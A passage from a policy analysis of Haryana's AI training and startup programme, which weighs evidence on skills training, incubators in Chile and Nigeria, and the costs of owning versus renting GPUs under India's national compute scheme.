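In a 2023 survey by the staffing company ManpowerGroup, however, 77 per cent of employers in 41 countries said they struggled to find the skills they needed, up from 31 per cent in 2010. IT and data skills were among those they wanted. This supports some training, but employers may mean that they can't find people at the wage they offer, or they may want experienced staff rather than people leaving a short course. The survey is also now a poor guide to junior technology jobs, because AI tools can do much of the routine coding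 and data work that beginners used to do.

Haryana's trainees will also face competition for jobs. *Centre launches nationwide AI skilling programme for 1 million youth* reports that the central government has launched AI training for 1 million young people, ten times Haryana's target, and hopes to finish within a year. Many of them could apply for the same jobs in Gurugram. The same report mentions commitments of nearly $70 billion to India's AI and data centre sectors, but much of that money will pay for buildings and equipment, and a data centre employs few people once it is running.

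These are reasons to put more of the money into helping people use AI in occupations that already need workers, such as accounting, nursing or machine repair. An accountant who learns to check invoices with AI can use that skill in an existing job. AI specialists will still find work if they are good enough, but the state would do better to train a few thousand of them well than to give tens of thousands a certificate that employers ignore.

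Most of Haryana's technology jobs are in and around Gurugram, hours away from districts in the west of the state. In Bangladesh, a month's training for garment work had a much larger effect when trainees also got help moving to the cities with factories. In Ethiopia, researchers paid jobseekers' transport costs and found little or no effect on employment four years after the payments ended. Trainees in western districts such as Sirsa may therefore benefit more from help with moving than from a few months of bus fares.

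Before setting the number of specialist places, Haryana could count the state's junior AI and software vacancies over several months and record the pay and number of applicants for each. If employers filled most of them within days, training more people would mainly add applicants for the same jobs. The case for specialist courses would be much stronger if vacancies with good wages stayed open for months.

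### What Haryana would have to measure

Suppose Haryana eventually announces that 41,000 of its 100,000 trainees have jobs. An auditor could check whether those people exist, attended the course and work for the employers listed in the records. A labour survey could show whether firms were hiring more people overall, or whether trainees had taken jobs that others would have got. Neither could show how many trainees got jobs because of the course. To estimate that number, the state needs to know what happened to similar people who did not take it.

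The easiest way to find out whether the longer courses raise employment is to allocate places by lottery, since there will probably be more applicants than places. To detect a 4-point rise in employment reliably, the state would need to follow about 2,400 people who won a place and 2,400 who did not. Detecting a 2-point rise would take about 9,500 in each group. That would be expensive for a charity but is feasible for a programme of this size. People who lost the first lottery could join a later course once the study had ended.

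The state should record who enrolled in these courses, who finished and who passed a test that the training company did not mark. It should then ask everyone who enrolled about work, hours and pay after six months and again after 18, as the Delhi researchers did. A lottery makes less sense for a short literacy course, where a practical test a few months later would show whether people remembered what they had learned. For people who already have jobs, the state should measure pay and quality of work instead of employment.

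Saini's promise of placements within a year also needs a definition of a placement. Under an earlier scheme, the state's Citizen Resources Information Department helped young people with IT training get jobs lasting up to two years, according to the Government of Haryana's *ITSYS Scheme*. The state could similarly keep Saini's promise by hiring many of the new trainees itself. They might gain useful experience, but their jobs would be weak evidence that private employers valued the course, so the state should count them separately and check what happens when their contracts end.

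The same department now runs the family ID, which already lists people's jobs and incomes. Using those records to measure trainees' success would cost almost nothing, but they need checking first, because the database once recorded a nine-year-old as earning Rs 6 lakh a year. Researchers in Colombia used social security records to follow trainees for up to a decade, and India's provident fund records could be used the same way for formal jobs. Telephone surveys would still be needed to find the many people who work for themselves or without a contract.

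## What studies of incubators and public computing show

Training helps people only if somebody hires them, and the plan to incubate more than 100 startups is partly an attempt to create employers. Incubators give young companies support such as advice, office space and introductions to investors. Economists have tested which of these help by comparing similar companies that did and didn't receive them. Haryana also wants to offer startups shared computers, and a national scheme that already does this has run into problems that the state could avoid.

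### What Haryana offers startups

The programme itself offers incubation, mentoring and shared computing, according to The Week. The state hasn't announced whether the 100 startups will also get grants or whether it will take shares in them, but they could probably apply for help under Haryana's 2022 startup policy. The table lists that policy's main terms, as given in Startup India's *States' Startup Ecosystem Ranking*, a central government assessment.

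| Support | Terms |
|---|---|
| Seed grant | Up to Rs 10 lakh to test an idea or build a prototype |
| Rent | Refund of 30% (45% for companies led by women), up to Rs 5 lakh for one year |
| Cloud computing | Refund of 75% of bills from data centres in Haryana, up to Rs 2.5 lakh a year for five years |
| Business acceleration courses | Refund of up to Rs 2.5 lakh a year |
| Patents | Refund of up to Rs 25 lakh |
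| Government contracts | Some tenders with easier rules on past experience and turnover |

Giving all 100 startups the largest seed grant would cost Rs 10 crore, about 2 per cent of the programme's budget. In September 2026 Saini was still promising the Rs 2,000-crore fund of funds "soon", according to Amar Ujala. Elets eGov also lists a Rs 20-crore state research fund and incubation centres on all the state industrial corporation's estates.

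To incubate 100 startups between December 2026 and March 2028, Haryana would have to admit more than six a month, which is faster than it has worked so far. Between January 2023 and November 2024, state-supported funds gave money to just over 30 startups, or between one and two a month.

The state could reach 100 sooner by relabelling companies it already helps. It told Startup India that it had supported more than 60 companies in its priority industries. In October 2026 Saini handed seed-funding cheques to 11 startups under the 2022 policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Haryana CM launches statewide entrepreneurship programme* (2026). A fair count for the AI programme would include these companies only if the programme gave them additional help.

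### Why survival rates mislead

Incubators often publish the share of their companies that are still in business. This figure can overstate an incubator's effect if it chose founders who already had customers, savings and experience. Suppose an incubator admits 100 of 500 applicants, and three years later 80 of the 100 survive, compared with half of those it rejected. If 75 of them would have survived anyway, the incubator saved five companies, rather than the 30 suggested by comparing the two survival rates.

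Survival is also a questionable goal, because a grant can keep a hopeless company going for another year when its founder would have done better to close it and take a job. Sales, staff numbers and private investment are better measures, but they too should be compared with those of similar companies that got no help.

### Evidence from Chile and Nigeria

Start-Up Chile, a government programme, gave each company it chose about $40,000 and shared office space, and took no equity. Judges scored the applicants, and the programme took roughly the top 100 in each round. A company in 99th place is probably not much better than one in 102nd, so Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee compared companies just above the cutoff with those just below it. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2018) found no evidence that the money and office space improved companies' results.

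About a fifth of the participants went on to win places in an entrepreneurship school, where they set goals and met regularly to account for their progress. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee again compared companies near the cutoff, and found that those that got into the school raised more money and grew larger than those that narrowly missed out. The school took only a few dozen companies in the period they studied, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from what the founders learned and how much from investors being impressed by the school's name. The method also can't show what the programme did for its strongest applicants, who were well above the cutoff.

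In Nigeria, money alone did help. The government's YouWiN! competition drew almost 24,000 applicants in its first year and gave 1,200 winners an average of nearly $50,000 each. Some won on their scores, but the organisers chose more than 700 by lottery from about 1,800 semi-finalists, which allowed a randomised comparison.

McKenzie's *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017) found that after three years, lottery winners who had applied to start a new business were 37 percentage points more likely than the losers to be running one. Existing businesses that won were 20 points more likely to have survived. Winning also raised the chance of having ten or more workers by over 20 points. The competition created an estimated 7,000 additional jobs at about $8,500 each, half the lowest cost in McKenzie's range for job training.

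The organisers had offered both winners and losers a four-day course in writing a business plan, so the course can't explain the gap between them. The grants seem to have worked mainly because they let people buy equipment and hire staff.

The two studies' findings can be reconciled by looking at who received the grants and what the money could buy. Many Nigerian businesses couldn't borrow, and $50,000 bought a great deal there. Start-Up Chile attracted technology founders, many from abroad, who may have been able to raise money elsewhere. An AI startup in Gurugram probably has more in common with the Chilean companies, and Haryana's largest seed grant, worth about $10,500, is far smaller than the grants in either study. The programme therefore seems likely to achieve more with demanding mentors and regular deadlines than with desks and small grants. Grants may matter more to founders in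 poorer districts, who have fewer investors nearby.

Judges may be poor at choosing companies. McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success Is Hard* (2019), found that judges' scores in the Nigerian competition had no relationship with later survival, employment, sales or profits. Haryana would therefore lose little by picking winners by lottery from applicants who met a basic standard. With 100 winners and 100 losers, the state could reliably detect only a difference in survival of about 20 percentage points or more, which is enough to find an effect as large as Nigeria's but not a modest one. Keeping every applicant's score would at least let researchers repeat the Chilean comparison after several intakes.

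### The Startup Warehouse in Gurugram

Haryana already has an incubator with NASSCOM, its chosen partner for the Gurugram AI centre. HARTRON and NASSCOM set up the Startup Warehouse, a 10,000-square-foot shared office with meeting rooms, backup power and a leased internet line. It opened with 40 seats and later grew to 80.

If each company has four people, the Warehouse holds 20 companies. A place of that size would need five intakes of only about three months each to host 100 companies by March 2028. The programme will need more space or have to support most of its startups without giving them an office.

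The Warehouse's results are hard to find. Startup India describes the facilities but doesn't give figures for how many companies have used them, how many are still trading or how many people they employ. It credits the state as a whole with connecting just over five startups with investors in 23 months. It ranks Haryana as a "Leader", but the assessment relies on documents the state submitted, and Haryana's percentile scores in six areas range from 10 to 83.

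The Warehouse offers something close to the office space that made no visible difference in Chile, though NASSCOM's contacts with large technology firms may make it more useful. HARTRON could find out by asking every company that has rented a seat, and every company it turned away, for its current staff numbers and revenue. The phone calls would take a few weeks, and the state could make them before it designs a larger, similar incubator.

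### Who pays for an idle processor

Developers train and run most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Daily Excelsior reported that the World Bank's team discussed "compute procurement models" with private firms in April 2026, but it didn't list them. The obvious options are to buy GPUs, rent them from cloud companies or help startups pay for their own computing.

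Buying GPUs, renting them and giving startups credits differ mainly in who bears the cost of idle machines. If Haryana buys GPUs, it pays for them even when nobody is using them. If it rents them by the hour, the cloud company takes that risk, but another customer may have booked the machines when a startup needs them. Credits let each startup choose its own supplier, and they cap the state's spending.

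Chips are also only part of what a state has to buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes computing as a stack of hardware, software and infrastructure, which includes data centres, networks and storage. A state that owns GPUs needs all of these and engineers to keep them running, while a state that uses credits needs an office that can check invoices.

### Idle machines in the national scheme

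The IndiaAI Mission mostly rents computing power. It approves private cloud companies and pays about 40 per cent of eligible users' bills, according to veda.ng, a website that has compiled the mission's figures. In March 2026 a minister told parliament that the scheme had 38,231 GPUs, Lokmat Times (2026) reported. Outlook Respawn's *india gpu rental market grows as ai compute access lags* cites a July figure of about 62,000, which seems to cover a wider group of machines.

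Users pay an average of about Rs 65 per GPU-hour, according to Free Press Journal's *IndiaAI Mission Gives Gujarat Massive AI Boost*, but powerful chips cost more. In May 2025 the lowest bids were Rs 153 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which developers often use to train large models, and Rs 323 for the newer B200. Taking off 40 per cent leaves Rs 92 and Rs 194. The Rs 92 figure matches the H100 price the government gave parliament two months later, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*.

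Even before the subsidy, the average bid in early 2025 was 42 per cent below the market rate, a minister told the Rajya Sabha (2025). Yet of the 33,099 GPUs that cloud companies had committed, the mission had assigned 12,638 and people were using only 7,418, or 22 per cent, according to Economic Times figures that veda.ng quotes.

Two reports on GPU use seem to conflict, probably because GPUs can be assigned without being used. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs in use in February, or 38 per cent. A month later, Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) put the share at a fifth. Takshashila's figure matches the share of GPUs assigned, so it may include GPUs that users had booked but not switched on.

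Telecomlive attributes this to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Startups also need official recognition and proof of earlier AI work, which excludes some of the new companies that incubators are meant to help. Outlook Respawn reports that founders faced a seven-day limit on some jobs and didn't know whether they could renew.

Take-up has grown since then. The mission had approved 190 projects by March 2026, of which 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to startups and small firms. By August it had approved 237, with 93.18 lakh GPU-hours between them, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would use all 38,231 GPUs for only ten days. But the total probably leaves out the companies building large models, because one of them, Sarvam AI, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, which is nearly twice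 as many hours.

By October, Indian AI companies had funding but were struggling to get chips, memory and power, according to Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that suppliers in the national scheme would probably sell capacity abroad. Startups can therefore go short while subsidised machines stand idle, if they can't get through the application process or the machines' owners find customers who pay more.

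This suggests that Haryana could start cheaply by employing a few people to help startups apply to the national scheme, and then paying part of their remaining bills. The average approved project received about 39,000 GPU-hours. If all 100 startups used that much at Rs 65 an hour, their bills would total about Rs 26 crore, but most would need far less. Haryana's existing cloud refund is too narrow because it covers only data centres inside the state.

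### The cost of owning 100 GPUs

Indian prices for buying GPUs are harder to find than rents. Yotta, a data centre company, plans to spend $7.5 billion on 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*. That is about $79,000 each, or Rs 75 lakh at the mid-2026 rate of roughly Rs 95 to the dollar. The sum may include buildings and networks, so the GPUs alone may cost less, but Haryana would be a much smaller customer and might get a worse price.

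Suppose Haryana bought 100 GPUs at that price, for Rs 75 crore, or about a sixth of the programme's budget. Suppose it also used them for five years and spent a tenth of the purchase price each year on electricity, staff and repairs. The GPUs would then cost Rs 22.5 crore a year, excluding interest. The table compares this with renting 100 B200s at the 2025 prices and paying only for the hours used.

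| | Busy 80% of the time | Busy 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Rs 22.5 crore a year (Rs 321 an hour) | Rs 22.5 crore a year (Rs 1,284 an hour) |
| Rent at full price | Rs 22.6 crore a year (Rs 323 an hour) | Rs 5.7 crore a year (Rs 323 an hour) |
| Rent with the national subsidy | Rs 13.6 crore a year (Rs 194 an hour) | Rs 3.4 crore a year (Rs 194 an hour) |

Owning breaks even with full-price renting only if the machines are busy about 80 per cent of the time. At 20 per cent, close to what the national scheme achieved, owning costs four times as much. Owning can't match the subsidised price, because even machines in constant use would cost Rs 257 an hour. The central government pays the difference between the full and subsidised prices, so the subsidy saves money for Haryana but not for India as a whole.

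These figures are rough, since Yotta's chips may not be B200s and rents have probably changed since May 2025. If rents fell by 20 per cent a year, they would average about Rs 217 over five years, and owning would cost more than renting even at full use. If the shortage pushed rents up by half, owning would be cheaper once the machines were in use a little over half the time. Haryana would need a good estimate of its startups' demand to justify the purchase, and it doesn't appear to have measured that demand.

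### Would a state facility be worth having?

Control of data is the best reason for the state to own a computing facility. Hospital scans and citizens' complaints are sensitive, and the state may not want them on machines shared with outside users. But running a finished model usually takes far less computing than training one, so the government's own work might need only a few secure GPUs, far fewer than a facility that serves 100 companies.

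A founder in Hisar can use a GPU in Mumbai over the internet almost as easily as one in Panchkula, so local access matters less than it might seem. If the state wants machines nearby, it may be able to rent space or capacity in a private data centre. Anant Raj, a property company, has opened a 7-megawatt data centre in Panchkula and has another 21 megawatts at Manesar, near Gurugram, according to Telecomlive's *Anant Raj launches 7 MW Panchkula data center*.

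After the October shortages, reliable supply is a stronger argument for owning machines, but reserving them could also secure it. In the 2025 bids, booking an H100 for a month cost 12 per cent less per hour than renting it on demand. The state could reserve a small number for its startups and buy extra hours when they needed more.

GPUs also age quickly. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev 2026) estimates that a GPU is out of date within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. Haryana has 23.5 years to repay its clean air loan. If the AI loan had similar terms and paid for GPUs, the state would still be repaying it long after discarding them.

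Sahdev would rather spend public money on data, because competition already makes computing cheaper each year while nobody else will collect data on India's many languages and dialects. Given the shortage, the claim about computing prices seems too strong, at least for now. The case for funding data applies well to Haryana, because its startups can rent GPUs from many companies but can get the state's road photographs or complaint records only from the state government. Executives and researchers who spoke to Business Standard (2026) also thought cheap computing was unlikely to close India's gap in AI by itself.

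On this evidence, Haryana should start with credits and reservations, spend a year recording how many hours its startups use, and buy machines only for work that keeps them in regular use.

### What other states have done

In September 2026 Gujarat opened a shared pool of GPUs to government departments, public institutions and selected AI startups, according to Prokerala's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026). A state company, Gujarat Informatics Limited, manages the pool and allocates time according to technical feasibility, priority and availability.

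The same company had already received subsidised GPUs from the IndiaAI Mission, Free Press Journal reported in August. Gujarat may therefore be passing national capacity on to local users instead of duplicating it. The only other Gujarat recipient the minister named was Amul, the dairy cooperative, so the national subsidy hadn't obviously reached the state's startups. The new service is too recent to have results.

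Telangana is a closer comparison for the Panchkula centre because it works with the same partner, Software Technology Parks of India. Their centre in Hyderabad gives mentoring, technology and funding to startups in gaming, visual effects and AI. It had supported 75 startups by February 2025, according to a reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), so a single centre can reach numbers close to Haryana's target. However, the reply includes no figures for the startups' sales, jobs or survival, and no comparison group. A national accelerator scheme, launched in 2021 to help about 300 startups in three years, had selected 175, according to the same reply.

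Odisha is relying on a large company instead. HCLTech plans a Rs 14,257-crore AI data centre there with some state assistance, according to The Pioneer's *Odisha* (2026). That is 30 times the budget of Haryana's whole programme, so Haryana can't sensibly compete on size.

### Where the two centres stand

Neither of Haryana's planned centres is known to have opened. In April 2026 the Press Trust of India called the Panchkula facility "proposed" and the Gurugram one "planned". Two months later, 5 Dariya News described both as "being established". The state has not published an opening date or GPU count for either centre.

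The Gurugram Centre of Excellence will probably open before the one in Panchkula. It will build on an existing technology hub, while Panchkula's has to start from scratch, according to The Mainstream's *Haryana to establish 2 AI centres of excellence in Panchkula and Gurugram*. The article names the same two industry partners as the programme's centres. This makes it more likely that the Centres of Excellence and the programme's centres are the same places under different names, though this is unconfirmed.

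Of the Rs 20 crore for each Centre of Excellence, only Rs 7 crore is for buildings and equipment, and the rest is for running costs. At Yotta's price, Rs 7 crore would buy nine GPUs. Nine GPUs could support a useful laboratory, but hardly an "advanced computing facility" for 100 companies.

The money also has to cover many subjects. The Gurugram centre is to work on healthcare, agriculture, education, the environment and public services, and the Panchkula centre on governance, financial inclusion, disaster management and citizen services. Kerala has the same Rs 20 crore for each of its two centres, but one of them covers only the use of AI in biology, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Kerala to host two AI CoE under India AI Mission* (2026). A centre with one field can hire a few specialists in it, which is difficult for a centre that covers five.

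The Panchkula site may not be mainly for startups. Saini said in June that the state's AI data centre there would collect data and match it through the family ID. A startup facility has to give many outsiders access, so the state would need to keep its systems separate from the welfare records, which most people must not be able to see.

The state government announced a similar facility for Panchkula in September 2018. Software Technology Parks of India was to build an incubation centre in the city's IT Park, with a data centre and mentoring and funding for startups, according to the website of former Chief Minister Manohar Lal Khattar (2018). The land cost about Rs 14.91 crore. It is unclear what happened to that plan or whether the new facility will use the same land.
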